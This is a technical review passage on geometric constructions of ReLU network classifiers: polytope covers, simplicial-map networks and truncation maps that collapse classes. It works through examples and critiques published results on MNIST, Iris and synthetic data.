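Other bounds use Betti numbers, which count the pieces and holes of a shape. In three dimensions, β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ the number of tunnels and β₂ the number of enclosed cavities. Lee and Ye's example is a rectangular block that a flat slot cuts in two, with two tunnels and three box-shaped cavities. The first layer has one node per face. The block has six faces, the slot adds two, each tunnel adds four and each cavity adds six, for a total of 6 + 2 + 8 + 18 = 34 nodes. The second layer has one node for the block and one for each of the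 six removed parts. That makes seven, which is also the sum of the Betti numbers, 2 + 2 + 3.

The example works because it specifies the shape of the holes. Stretching or bending a shape doesn't change its Betti numbers, but it can change how many nodes a network needs to represent the shape. A triangle and a three-pointed crown are both one piece without holes. Three nodes are enough to represent the triangle. But a straight line through the crown's points enters and leaves the class three times, so the network's output must change sign six times along it. That takes at least five bends, and three nodes provide at most three. More generally, Lee and colleagues prove that for any given network size, attaching a long enough zigzag to a shape makes it impossible for a network of that size to represent, without changing the shape's topology.

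*Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2026) derives newer width bounds from Betti numbers. These bounds use the Betti numbers of the shape that a network's outputs form, rather than those of the region it assigns to a class.

### Reading a covering from a trained network

All of this assumes that someone already has the polytopes. Lee and Ye note that no general method for finding them is known. Lee and colleagues therefore let gradient descent look for them, using a network whose form forces each second-layer node to mark a convex region. Each of these nodes computes

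T(x) = λ + the sum of vₖ·ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ), with every vₖ negative,

where λ is a positive constant (5 in most of their experiments). T equals λ exactly where none of the first-layer nodes is active, and that region is a convex polytope with one face per node. Around it is a sloping zone where T lies between 0 and λ. If no training point lies in any sloping zone, the polytopes form a cover that classifies the training data exactly as the network does.

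Training has to keep every vₖ negative. Lee and colleagues start each one below −√(|wₖ|² + bₖ²), which makes vₖ² − |wₖ|² − bₖ² positive. Gradient descent with very small steps leaves this quantity unchanged, so vₖ can never reach 0 and change sign.

They then alternate training with a compression step:

1. Train the network for 1,000 steps of gradient descent.
2. For each polytope, find the faces that are redundant because another face already excludes the same training points. Remove the one with the smallest weights.
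3. If a training point lies in the sloping zone, multiply the weights of the nodes active there by a factor above 1, which makes the slope steeper and narrower.
4. Repeat from step 1. At the end, keep compressing until no training point lies on a slope.

A one-dimensional case shows the effect of step 3. With λ = 1 and a single node, let T = 1 − ReLU(x − 1). The region where T is positive extends to x = 2, and a training point at 1.5 has T = 0.5. Doubling all the node's weights quadruples its contribution, so T becomes 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 1). The point at 1.5 now has T = −1 and lies outside the region. If it belongs to the class, the network now misclassifies it, and further training has to correct the error.

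The redundancy test printed in step 2 swaps the two faces, so it would pick the face that excludes more points. It also lets every face pass, because it compares each face with itself. The text makes the intended test clear, and these errors don't undermine the results because the authors check the accuracy of the finished cover.

Lee and colleagues describe two other methods. One takes any trained network with a single hidden layer and splits its output into a part that curves upwards and a part that curves downwards. Slicing these parts at different heights gives convex polytopes. The other starts from the data and trains one polytope at a time. The first polytope encloses all of class A, the second encloses the points of class B inside the first, the third encloses the points of class A inside the second, and so on. The table compares the methods on the Swiss roll.

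| Method | Polytopes | Faces | Guaranteed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress a network with 16 polytope nodes | 16 | 72 | Yes |
| Slice an ordinary network with 50 hidden nodes | 68 | Not computed | Yes |
| Train one polytope at a time | 4 | 17 | No |

The last method used three fewer faces than the hand-drawn cover. It finished in every experiment, but it is not guaranteed to finish. All three methods produce far coarser descriptions than the division of the input space that any ReLU network makes. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) found that the number of pieces in that division grows exponentially with the network's depth and width.

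### Face counts for three image collections

Lee and colleagues applied compression to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each class, they looked for the polytope with the fewest faces that separates the class from the other nine. They also tried enclosing the other nine classes and leaving the chosen one outside. For each MNIST digit, a single polytope was enough.

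| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces to enclose the digit | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Faces to enclose all the others | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

The smaller numbers in each column add up to 47, so by Theorem 3.4 a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 47 and 10 nodes, and ten outputs can represent these covers. It has about 37,000 weights, nearly all of them in the first layer. Hajnal's smallest set of networks for MNIST has about five times as many parameters, but it classifies every training image correctly.

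Some classes in the other collections needed a second polytope. In Fashion-MNIST, trousers needed four faces, and enclosing everything else took three. T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts, which look alike, needed 12 to 16 faces in two polytopes. The CIFAR-10 classes needed 18 to 32 faces. Lee and colleagues give hidden layers of 90 and 14 nodes for Fashion-MNIST and 178 and 12 for CIFAR-10, but the smallest entries in their CIFAR-10 table add up to 173 faces and 11 polytopes.

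These networks are described as able to "completely classify" the data, but the target accuracy was 99.99 percent. On MNIST's 70,000 images, that allows seven errors for each digit, so up to 70 images could have at least one wrong answer across the ten digits. The networks also aren't known to be the smallest possible, because the compression hasn't been shown to find the fewest faces. Its results seem repeatable. Two runs for the digit 0, both from small starting weights, each produced four faces, and the directions of the faces closely matched between runs. Two runs for the digit 8 also mostly agreed.

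These polytopes also cover the data very loosely. In 784 dimensions, a bounded polytope needs at least 785 faces, so one with four faces extends without limit in most directions. The whole MNIST network uses only 47 weighted sums of the pixels, so an image can change in at least 737 independent directions without affecting any of the network's scores. The polytope for 0 separates the zeros from the other digits in the collection, but it also contains countless images that look nothing like a zero.

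### No measurement on new images

Lee and colleagues fitted the covers to the training and test images together, so the 99.99 percent is a training accuracy, and no images were left to test the covers on. The counts describe the geometry of these particular collections and can't show how well a 784-47-10-10 network would do on new digits. Fitting the covers to the 60,000 training images alone and testing them on the other 10,000 would measure that.

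An experiment with wrong labels gives some indirect evidence. Lee and colleagues replaced a share of the images in class 1 of each collection with random images from other classes. They then counted the faces a single polytope needed to reach 99.9 percent accuracy, averaged over five repetitions.

| Share replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (the digit 1) | 3 | 5.2 | 29.2 | 46.6 | 64.0 | 52.4 |
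| Fashion-MNIST (trousers) | 3 | 4.6 | 39.0 | 57.4 | 77.0 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (cars) | 12 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 28.4 | 35.6 |

When 90 percent of its images are replaced, the "class" is practically a random selection, yet one polytope can still separate it from the rest. So only a polytope with very few faces is a sign of a real pattern. For MNIST, the real digit needs 3 faces and the random selection about 52. For CIFAR-10, the random selection needs only three times as many faces as the real class, so a low count is weaker evidence there. The small rise in faces at 1 percent means little in any of the collections, because the accuracy target allows about 60 errors in 60,000 images, as many as there are replacements.

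### Whether gradient descent finds the faces

Lee and colleagues also claim that gradient descent arrives at these networks without the special constraints. Their evidence is two shapes in the plane, a pair of triangles and the hexagon with a pentagonal hole, which Lee and Ye had already used. Lee and Ye labelled 1,600 points on a square grid by whether each lay in the shape, and trained networks of the size the construction prescribes. For the triangles, this meant six nodes in the first hidden layer and two in the second. (The 2024 paper gives a single hidden layer of two nodes, which can't enclose a bounded region in the plane.) In the successful runs, the lines of the first-layer nodes settled along the sides of the shapes, and each second-layer node marked one polygon.

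Lee and Ye stress that the results "are heavily dependent on the initialization". They compared eight ways of setting the starting weights, including the standard random ones. One was to set the weights by hand so that training would lead to the constructed network, and it did. The experiments show that gradient descent can reach such a network and stay there, but not that it usually does so from a random start or when the network has more nodes than necessary.

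The 2024 paper also proves that when one polytope separates the classes, there is a sequence of small changes from certain starting weights that steadily reduces the error to zero. Lee and colleagues call this "strong evidence" that gradient descent converges, but acknowledge that it is not a proof. They choose the changes by hand, while gradient descent might take a different path or stall where the gradient vanishes.

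The assumptions also fix most of the solution before training. The network must have one node for each face, and each node must start close to its face and point in exactly the right direction, so only its position and steepness remain to be learned. The theorem also requires that few training points lie near the polytope's edges, where two faces meet. In the squared-error version, if there are four faces and the sloping zone can start up to ten times as wide as the gap between the data and the polytope's surface, the region around the edges can contain at most about 2.5 percent as many points as the region around the faces.

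For their main result, Liu and Yang draw the weights of two hidden layers at random and choose only the output weights to suit the classes. If the layers are wide enough, the network separates the classes with high probability, under a condition on the directions in which the convex pieces extend. The width their proof requires can grow exponentially with the number of pieces in one class, and no node represents a particular region.

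The condition on directions matters for unbounded classes. Suppose one class is a horizontal strip that starts at x = 0 and extends right forever, and the other is two parallel strips, one above it and one below. Two nodes with exactly horizontal lines can separate the classes. A random line is practically never exactly horizontal, so it eventually crosses the strips, and Liu and Yang prove that a random network of any fixed size fails with probability 1.

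## Networks built from triangulations

A convex polytope gives every point inside it the same label. Simplicial-map neural networks, which Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and Gutiérrez-Naranjo have developed since 2019, instead use simplices with labelled training examples at their corners. The network labels a new point by blending the labels at the corners of the simplex that contains it.

### Blending the labels at the corners

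A Delaunay triangulation divides the space between the examples into simplices. In n dimensions, n + 1 examples form a Delaunay simplex if some ball has all of them on its surface and no example inside. The Voronoi cells of these examples meet at the centre of that ball, so the triangulation and the Voronoi diagram hold the same information.

Barycentric coordinates describe where a point lies within its simplex. They are weights, one per corner, that add up to 1 and make the point the weighted average of the corners. In one example triangle, the first two corners belong to class 0 and the third belongs to class 1.

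| Corner | Class | Weight of the corner at (x, y) | At (0.05, −0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−¼, −¼) | 0 | −2x − 2y | 0.2 |
| (−¼, ¼) | 0 | 2y + ½ | 0.2 |
| (¼, −¼) | 1 | 2x + ½ | 0.6 |

Class 0 scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and class 1 scores 0.6, so the network chooses class 1.

A single node can compute each weight, which is 1 at its own corner, 0 on the opposite side and negative beyond that side. A point therefore lies in the triangle exactly when none of the three weights is negative.

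Blending can give a point a different class from that of its nearest example. In an equilateral triangle with the same labels, a point with weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 is closest to the class 1 corner but gets class 0, because the two class 0 corners have a combined weight of 0.6.

The triangulation isn't always unique. Adding the corner (¼, ¼) completes a square whose four corners lie on one circle, and either diagonal splits the square into two valid triangles. If opposite corners had the same label, as in XOR, the choice of diagonal would decide the class of the centre. Ties like this are likely in data with rounded measurements, such as the Iris dataset.

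### The original network and a fault in its formula

*Two-hidden-layer Feed-forward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2019) used the idea to approximate continuous functions without training. The first hidden layer has n + 1 nodes for each simplex, which compute the input's weights for that simplex. The second layer adds the weights of corners that share a label. The output layer checks that none of these sums is negative and turns them into an answer.

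That check comes one layer too late, because the second layer has already added together the input's weights for every simplex, including those it lies outside. Suppose there are three training examples on a line, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 1. For an input x, the segment from 0 to 1 gives A a weight of 1 − x and B a weight of x. The segment from 1 to 2 gives B a weight of 2 − x and A a weight of x − 1. The totals are 0 for A and 2 for B at every x, so the network misclassifies both class A examples. This fault can't appear in the paper's worked example, which has only one simplex.

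Later versions fix this by first finding the simplex that contains the input, then setting all weights outside it to 0. When the input is a training example, that example has weight 1 and every other corner has weight 0, so training accuracy is 100 percent if no two identical examples have different labels.

To approximate a function more closely, Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues cut the simplices into smaller ones by barycentric subdivision. This adds a corner at the centre of every side, face and simplex, and divides each n-dimensional simplex into (n + 1)! pieces. A triangle becomes six triangles, and a tetrahedron becomes 24 tetrahedra. (The paper's example has 16 tetrahedra and 64 first-layer nodes, but its formula gives 24 and 96.) The proof guarantees only that each subdivision shrinks the longest side to at most n/(n + 1) of its length. For tetrahedra, halving the longest side can take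 three subdivisions, which turn each tetrahedron into 13,824.

### The "unknown" label

A Delaunay triangulation covers only the space between the outermost examples. For classification, *Simplicial-Map Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues, 2021) therefore surrounds the data with a convex polytope, gives its corners an extra label, "unknown", and includes them in the triangulation. The network labels a point "unknown" when these corners together have more weight than the examples of any one class.

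The placement of the polytope, which the designer chooses, determines how far an input can be from the examples before the network classifies it as "unknown". Suppose class A has an example at 0, class B has one at 10, and the polytope's corners are at −2 and 12. An input at −1.5 is "unknown", although it is only 1.5 from an example. Moving the left corner to −20 would put the same input in class A.

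The network assigns an input at 4 to class A, although the nearest example is 4 away. The "unknown" corners have no weight there, and would have none even if the two examples were a thousand units apart. The "unknown" label therefore marks the outside of the data but not the gaps within it. The RCE network, by contrast, returns "unidentified" anywhere that no ball covers.

### What the robustness theorem guarantees

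An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a different label. Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues call a network robust to attacks of size r if no change of length r or less moves any input from one class to another. The basic simplicial-map network isn't robust in this sense, because two inputs on either side of a class border can be arbitrarily close together.

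Their theorem applies to any labelled training set whose points allow a proper triangulation and in which identical examples have the same label. It states that another network with two hidden layers classifies all the examples correctly and is robust to attacks of size r, provided r is smaller than the distance from the class borders to the points where one label has the entire weight. The training examples are such points, so r must be less than half the distance between any two neighbouring examples with different labels.

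The construction widens the border into a band. In the example on the line, the border between A and B is at 5. With r = 1, the new network gives every input between 4 and 6 an exact tie, which counts as having no class. An attacker can still move an input from 3.9 to 4.9, but the result is a tie rather than class B. The network is robust because it assigns no class near the border. The paper includes no measurement of how many real inputs would fall in the band.

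The proof also has a small gap. It measures the width of the band along lines that can meet the border at a slant, so in thin triangles the band can be narrower than intended. A wider band would fix this but would require a tighter limit on r.

Building the band also makes the network much larger, because it requires repeated subdivision. The paper's illustration uses three rounds of subdivision for a single training example on a line. With the four measurements in the Iris dataset, each round would multiply the number of simplices by 5! = 120.

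### Removing simplices that don't affect the borders

In *Optimizing the Simplicial-Map Neural Network Architecture*, Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2021) reduced the network's size by keeping only the examples that belong to at least one simplex with mixed labels, then triangulating again. On 1,797 small images of digits, first reduced to two coordinates each, this cut the number of triangles from 3,596 to 604, and the smaller network performed identically to the original. With a million artificial points in three dimensions, the number of tetrahedra fell from 6.8 million to 1.9 million.

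The paper defers a full proof that the two networks agree, but the argument is short. Removing examples can't put another example inside an empty ball, so every mixed simplex remains. Each gap between the mixed simplices has corners of a single class, so any simplices that fill it give the same label as before.

The first triangulation still has to be computed. With N examples in n dimensions, the time this takes can grow in proportion to N raised to the power n/2, with the exponent rounded up. For 1,000 examples, that is about a million steps in four dimensions and 10¹⁵ in ten.

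### Learning the labels at the corners

In their 2023 paper on a trainable version, Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues say that nobody used these networks in practice because the triangulation takes too much computation and the networks overfit. The fixed design overfits because a mislabelled example keeps its wrong label and affects every simplex around it.

The trainable version triangulates only a subset of the training examples, called the support set. Each corner has an adjustable score for each class instead of a fixed label, and gradient descent fits these scores to all the training examples. The triangulation doesn't change during training, so the program computes the barycentric weights only once.

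Suppose the point (0.05, −0.15) from the first example is a training example of class 0 outside the support set. The corners start with scores of 1 for their own class and 0 for the other, so the blended scores are 0.4 for class 0 and 0.6 for class 1. Softmax turns these into shares of 0.45 and 0.55. The share for class 0 should have been 1, so it is 0.55 too low. With a step size of 1, each corner's class 0 score rises and its class 1 score falls by 0.55 times the corner's weight. These changes are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.33 for the three corners. The blended scores become 0.64 and 0.36, and the network now chooses class 0.

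If every training example is a corner, training makes little difference. Each example has weight 1 on itself and 0 on all other corners, so training on it changes only the scores at that corner, and the network learns the same labels that the original design would have given it. Any protection against overfitting has to come from using fewer corners.

The trainable version also drops the "unknown" label and replaces the polytope with a sphere around the data. For an input outside the triangulation, it forms a temporary simplex from an outer face of the triangulation and the point where a line from the centre through the input meets the sphere. That point has no scores, so it contributes nothing to the output. In the square example, with a sphere of radius 1, the input (0, ½) gets a weight of ⅓ on each of the two upper corners and on the temporary corner (0, 1). As an input approaches the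 sphere, the softmax shares become equal.

### Comparison with an ordinary network

Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues generated four artificial datasets of 5,000 points in two classes, with two to five features. They used 3,750 points for training and the rest for testing. They chose a support set so that every training example lay within a given distance of a support example. The ordinary network had hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLU nodes. The table gives mean accuracy over 100 repetitions, with the number of corners in brackets.

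| Features | Largest support set | Most accurate set | Smallest set | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% (3,560) | 90% (626) | 87% (53) | 91% |
| 3 | 76% (3,750) | 81% (413) | 81% (413) | 80% |
| 4 | 69% (3,728) | 73% (316) | 72% (26) | 72% |
| 5 | 77% (3,743) | 81% (1,699) | 74% (17) | 80% |

The largest support sets contain nearly all the training examples, so networks built from them score about as well as the original design would. Using fewer corners raised scores by three to five points, which roughly measures how much the original design overfits.

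The best simplicial-map networks scored about the same as the ordinary network. Their one-point leads in three to five dimensions are weak evidence of an advantage, because the choice of 1,250 test points alone gives a score of 80 percent a standard error of about 1.1 points. The paper also doesn't describe a way to choose the size of the support set without looking at these results.

The simplicial-map networks' results varied much less between repetitions, with a variance between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² for the ordinary network. When the triangulation is fixed, the training error has no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck, so the random starting point matters little.

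The choice of corners can matter more than their number. In another test with two features, 48 corners chosen by the distance rule gave 94 percent accuracy. A method that picks 75 representative examples and avoids outliers gave 79 percent, while a variant that keeps outliers gave 93 percent. Outliers probably help because they extend the triangulation, so fewer inputs fall outside it.

On Iris, Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues used all 112 training flowers as corners and classified 35 of the remaining 38 correctly (92 percent). This is slightly below the box network's 95 to 96 percent, but with so few test flowers the difference could easily be due to chance.

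### SIMAP and later designs

*SIMAP* (Gonzalez-Diaz, Gutiérrez-Naranjo and Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2024) avoids the Delaunay triangulation. It scales the n-dimensional data to fit in a box with sides of length 1 and encloses that box in one large simplex, with corners at the origin and at distance n along each axis. Training the scores at these n + 1 corners gives an ordinary linear classifier. Barycentric subdivision then adds corners. Their scores start as averages of the old ones, so the output doesn't change until training resumes.

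The program never has to list the pieces. It sorts an input's weights from largest to smallest, b₁ to bₙ₊₁, and the new weights are

1·(b₁ − b₂), 2·(b₂ − b₃), …, n·(bₙ − bₙ₊₁), (n + 1)·bₙ₊₁.

In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the point (½, ½) has weights ½, ¼ and ¼. After one subdivision, its weights are ¼ on the corner (0, 0), ¾ on the triangle's centre and 0 on the middle of a side.

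A triangle subdivided once has six pieces but only seven corners, because neighbouring pieces share them. With two classes, only the difference between the two scores at each corner matters, so the network has seven adjustable numbers and can label at most seven points in every possible way. Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues overstate this flexibility. They treat the pieces as independent classifiers and conclude that the network can label some set of 6 × 3 = 18 points in every possible way.

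SIMAP can overfit quickly. On 500 artificial points with five features, two subdivisions raised training accuracy from 87 to 92 percent but lowered held-out accuracy from 87 to 76 percent. The SIMAP paper recommends one subdivision, although in its table one subdivision improved held-out accuracy only in two dimensions, from 87 to 91 percent.

SIMAP can also serve as the last layer of a conventionally trained image network. In a test on MNIST, the earlier layers reduced each image to four numbers, which SIMAP then classified. Held-out accuracy was 97 percent without subdivision and 98 percent with one or two subdivisions, the same as for the original image network.

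In *Barycentric Neural Networks and Length-Weighted Persistent Entropy Loss* (2025), Gutiérrez-Naranjo and two co-authors train the positions of the corners instead. They adjust eight points on a line until the straight segments between them follow a noisy sine curve. Training with their error measure, which compares the sizes of the peaks and valleys, gave a closer fit after 50 rounds than training with standard measures. The experiments cover only functions of one variable. The printed formula for joining the segments divides by the number of segments with a positive output, so it fails wherever the curve is negative.

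*Sparsely connected neural network representation of Lagrange finite element function* (2026) uses a first layer of barycentric weights for finite elements, the small pieces into which engineers divide an object to simulate it. The network reproduces any function that is linear on each piece and continuous across the pieces. The division into pieces is given as part of the problem, so it doesn't have to be derived from data.

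### Explanations that list the corner examples

Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues explain a prediction by listing the training examples at the corners of the simplex and how much each contributes to each class. A corner's contribution to a class is its barycentric weight times its learned score for that class. They illustrate this with a test flower from the Iris dataset that has sepals of 5.5 by 2.4 centimetres and petals of 3.8 by 1.1. The weights and distances below are calculated from the measurements they give for the five corner flowers.

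| Corner flower | Species | Distance from the test flower | Barycentric weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 0.14 cm | 0.63 |
| 69 | 1 | 0.30 cm | 0.22 |
| 84 | 1 | 0.72 cm | 0.08 |
| 55 | 1 | 1.09 cm | 0.04 |
| 26 | 2 | 1.37 cm | 0.03 |

This explanation is clear because the new flower is almost identical to flower 95, and four of the five corners belong to the species that the network chose. By the printed measurements, flower 84 is five times as far from the new flower as flower 95 is, and the weights follow the order of the distances exactly. The paper notes that these two flowers contribute very differently, but its description of them as similarly close to the new flower does not match the measurements.

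They are right that this need not happen, and the list can even leave out the most similar example. Suppose the training examples are at (0, 0), (10, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −30). The Delaunay triangulation consists of two triangles that share the side from (0, 0) to (10, 0). A new point at (5, −0.5) lies in the lower triangle, so the explanation lists (0, 0) and (10, 0) with weights of 0.49 each, and (5, −30) with 0.02. It omits the nearest example, (5, 1), which is only 1.5 away, because that example belongs to the other triangle.

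The learned scores are harder to explain than the weights. In the Iris network, every training flower is a corner, so each flower's scores depend only on its own label and the random start. With a smaller support set, a corner's scores also depend on all the training examples in the simplices around it, which the explanation doesn't list. A corner from class 1 can count towards class 0 because most of its neighbours belong to class 0.

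The explanation gives no direct information about which measurements mattered, as the paper acknowledges. The list also gets longer with every measurement. With n measurements it can contain n + 1 examples, which makes five for Iris, 14 for Wine and 785 for an MNIST image with all its pixels. If the weights were equal, each of those 785 images would account for about 0.13 percent of the answer, and probably no one could use such a list.

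First reducing the images to a few numbers shortens the list, but the explanation then covers only the step after the reduction. In SIMAP's MNIST experiment, a conventionally trained network largely separates the digits before the simplex is applied. SIMAP's corners are also no longer training examples. Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues say this makes the model more interpretable because the whole process becomes transparent, but the corners can no longer be shown to a person as example flowers or digits.

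## Networks whose layers collapse regions to points

In the designs so far, a node or a small group of nodes represents a region. In Chen and Muñoz Ewald's networks, each hidden layer as a whole corresponds to one class. It moves all the training points of that class to a single point and leaves the other classes where they are.

### A layer as a movement of points

A layer of ReLU nodes turns an input x into σ(Wx + b). The matrix W holds the nodes' weights, the vector b holds their biases, and σ replaces every negative coordinate with 0. The result is a list of node outputs, which is hard to compare with the original data. Chen and Muñoz Ewald therefore undo the weights and biases after the ReLU has acted. This gives the truncation map, which they also used in *Geometric structure of shallow neural networks and constructive L^2 cost minimization* (2023):

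τ(x) = W⁻¹(σ(Wx + b) − b).

It sends each point of the input space to a point of the same space. (If the layer has fewer nodes than inputs, a generalised inverse replaces W⁻¹.)

In the simplest case, W is the identity matrix and b = −p for some point p. Then τ(x) = σ(x − p) + p, which is the larger of x and p in each coordinate. With p = (4, 3), the point (9, 10) stays in place, (1, 2) moves to (4, 3), and (11, 1) moves to (11, 3). Points above and to the right of p stay in place, points below and to the left collapse to p, and points in the other two quarters of the plane move onto the edges of the upper-right quarter.

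Chen and Muñoz Ewald prove that if no layer is wider than the one before it and the weight matrices have full rank, the whole network gives the same output as a series of truncation maps followed by one linear step.

### Two cones

With other weights, the quarters become slanted sectors. Muñoz Ewald (2025), in *Explicit Neural Network Classifiers for Non-Separable Data*, describes them completely. For an invertible W, let p = −W⁻¹b and let v₁, …, vₙ be the columns of W⁻¹. Every point can be written as

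x = p + a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ,

and the truncation map replaces each negative aᵢ with 0. The points with no negative aᵢ form a forward cone, which stays unchanged. The points with no positive aᵢ form a backward cone, which collapses to the tip p. All other points move onto the sides of the forward cone. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, reached the same description independently, building on earlier work by Carlsson.

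There are 2ⁿ sectors, so the two cones can be a tiny part of the space. The widest round cone that fits into a right-angled sector has an opening angle of 90° in two dimensions, 71° in three and about 4° in 784. Chen and Muñoz Ewald avoid this limit by choosing a W that first squeezes all directions perpendicular to the cone's axis, so that a cone with any opening angle below 180° fits. Close to 180°, the two cones fill almost all of the space and the gap between them is nearly a hyperplane. So if a hyperplane separates one class from the rest of a finite training set, some layer can collapse that class to a point on the hyperplane without moving the rest.

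### Collapsing one class after another

Suppose class A has the points (1, 2) and (3, 0), and class B has (9, 10) and (11, 8). The network should output (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B.

1. The first hidden layer takes the coordinatewise maximum with (4, 3). Class A collapses to (4, 3) and class B stays in place.
2. The second takes the coordinatewise minimum with (8, 7), which is a truncation map with W = −I. Class B collapses to (8, 7), and (4, 3) stays in place.
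3. The output layer sends (4, 3) to (1, 0) and (8, 7) to (0, 1).

Each layer receives the previous layer's outputs, so its weights must account for the earlier changes of coordinates. The table shows the finished network, with the moved points in the second and fourth rows.

| Stage | Class A point (1, 2) | Class B point (9, 10) | New point (11, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer: ReLU(x − 4), ReLU(y − 3) | 0, 0 | 5, 7 | 7, 2 |
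| Position after the first layer | (4, 3) | (9, 10) | (11, 5) |
| Second layer: 4 minus each output above, then ReLU | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Position after the second layer | (4, 3) | (8, 7) | (8, 5) |
| Score for A: −1.75g + 2h | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Score for B: 0.75g − h + 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Here g and h are the outputs of the second layer.

The training loss is half the sum of the squared distances between the outputs and the correct label vectors. Chen and Muñoz Ewald show that a closely related loss, which averages over each class separately, splits into the spread of the outputs within each class and the distance between each class's average output and its label. The hidden layers reduce the first part to zero by collapsing each class to a point. The output layer reduces the second to zero, because a linear map can send any linearly independent points to any chosen targets. (Points are linearly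 independent if none is a weighted sum of the others.) When both parts are zero, every output matches its label, so the training loss is also zero.

The new point (11, 5) is 3 units from a class B example and more than 9 from both class A examples, yet the network assigns it to class A. It lies in a sector that the second layer flattens, and the construction controls only where the training points go.

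### Which data qualify

Chen and Muñoz Ewald call data sequentially linearly separable if the classes can be ordered so that a hyperplane separates each class from all later classes and from the points to which earlier classes have collapsed. The class averages must also be linearly independent, which requires at least as many measurements per data point as there are classes.

The order in which classes collapse can matter. Suppose class A has points at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), class B has one at (3, 1), and class C has one at (0, 5). (A third coordinate, equal to 1 for every point, makes the class averages linearly independent.) Class B can never collapse before class A. It lies inside the triangle formed by the other points, so no line can separate it at first. The line y = 0.5 separates class A from the others. Once class A has collapsed to (0.25, 0.5), the line x = 2 separates class B, and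 then y = 3.5 separates class C.

The definition also requires each tip to lie on the line segment from the class's average to the centre, which is the average of all the class averages. This excludes some data that a line can separate. For example, if class A has points at (−20, 1) and (0, 1) and class B has one at (1, 1), the line x = 0.5 separates them. But class A's segment runs from (−10, 1) to (−4.5, 1), which is between its own two points, so no separating line can cross it. A tip at (0.5, 1) would work equally well here. The requirement only ensures that the tips are linearly independent.

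A more serious restriction is that a single hyperplane must separate the first class from all the others. Hajnal found that no digit in the MNIST training images meets this condition, so the construction fails at its first step on the raw pixels. Seven of the ten digits do meet it in the 10,000 test images alone, but Hajnal attributes this to the smaller sample. Chen and Muñoz Ewald suggest that the first layers of a larger network might move such data into a higher-dimensional space where their condition holds, but they don't construct those layers.

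### Depth, width and number of weights

For Q classes, the network has Q hidden layers and an output layer. If the data are sequentially separable and have M measurements per example, each hidden layer has M nodes. For data the size of MNIST, that would be ten hidden layers of 784 nodes each and about 6.2 million weights. The only free choices for each class are an opening angle, an axis with M coordinates and the position of the tip on its segment. That makes Q(M + 2) numbers in total, or 7,860 for MNIST, and the class averages and labels determine everything else.

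The angle can take any value between some minimum and 180°, so infinitely many networks have zero loss. They give the same outputs on the training data but can give different outputs on new points.

Chen and Muñoz Ewald's 2024 paper, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2025, also gives a much smaller network for data in tight clusters. Let δ be the largest distance from any training point to its class average. Besides linear independence, the result requires two conditions:

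- δ is less than a quarter of the distance from the centre to the nearest class average.
- For each class, some cone with its tip at the class average, its axis towards the centre and an opening below 180° contains balls of radius 4δ around all the other class averages.

Each layer then places its tip between 2δ and 3δ from the class average, towards the centre. The first hidden layer can reduce the M measurements to Q, and all later layers have Q nodes. This takes QM weights in the first layer and Q² in each of the other Q layers, so Q(M + Q²) in total. For MNIST's dimensions that is 8,840 weights, plus 110 biases that the formula leaves out. The weight count doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

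These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The two-class example fails the first one, since δ and a quarter of the distance are both √2, but its network still has zero loss.

Networks this small need some structure in the data. *On non-approximability of zero loss global L^2 minimizers by gradient descent* (Chen and Muñoz Ewald, 2023) argues that a ReLU network can't reach zero loss on "generic" data if it has fewer parameters than output values to match. MNIST has 600,000 such values, ten for each training image. But the paper describes generic data only as "highly random and unstructured", and tight clusters aren't the only structure that helps. Hajnal's ten binary networks give exactly the right 0s and 1s for all 60,000 images. Two ReLU nodes that form a ramp too narrow to contain any training image could replace each of their 243 first-layer step nodes, and a single ReLU node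 could replace each of their 128 AND nodes. Joined into one fully connected network, they would have hidden layers of 486 and 128 nodes, ten outputs, and about 445,000 parameters, including many zeros in the last two layers. That network would reach zero loss with fewer parameters than output values, on data that isn't sequentially separable.

### One class surrounded by another

The constructions above can't handle a class that another class surrounds, because no hyperplane separates the two. Extra layers of the same width wouldn't help. Muñoz Ewald cites a proof by Johnson that ReLU networks no wider than their input can't approximate functions with a bounded level set, such as one that marks off a bounded region.

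Muñoz Ewald solves this for two classes by adding one dimension. Suppose one class lies inside a simplex and the other lies outside it.

1. Give every point an extra coordinate equal to 0.
2. Choose a tip p away from the resulting flat sheet, and draw the backward cone from p through the corners of the simplex.
3. The cone meets the sheet exactly in the simplex, so the first hidden layer collapses the inner class to p. No point of the outer class reaches p.
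4. A hyperplane close to p now separates the classes. A second hidden layer and an output layer finish the classification.

With n measurements, the first hidden layer needs n + 1 nodes and the second needs between 2 and n + 1.

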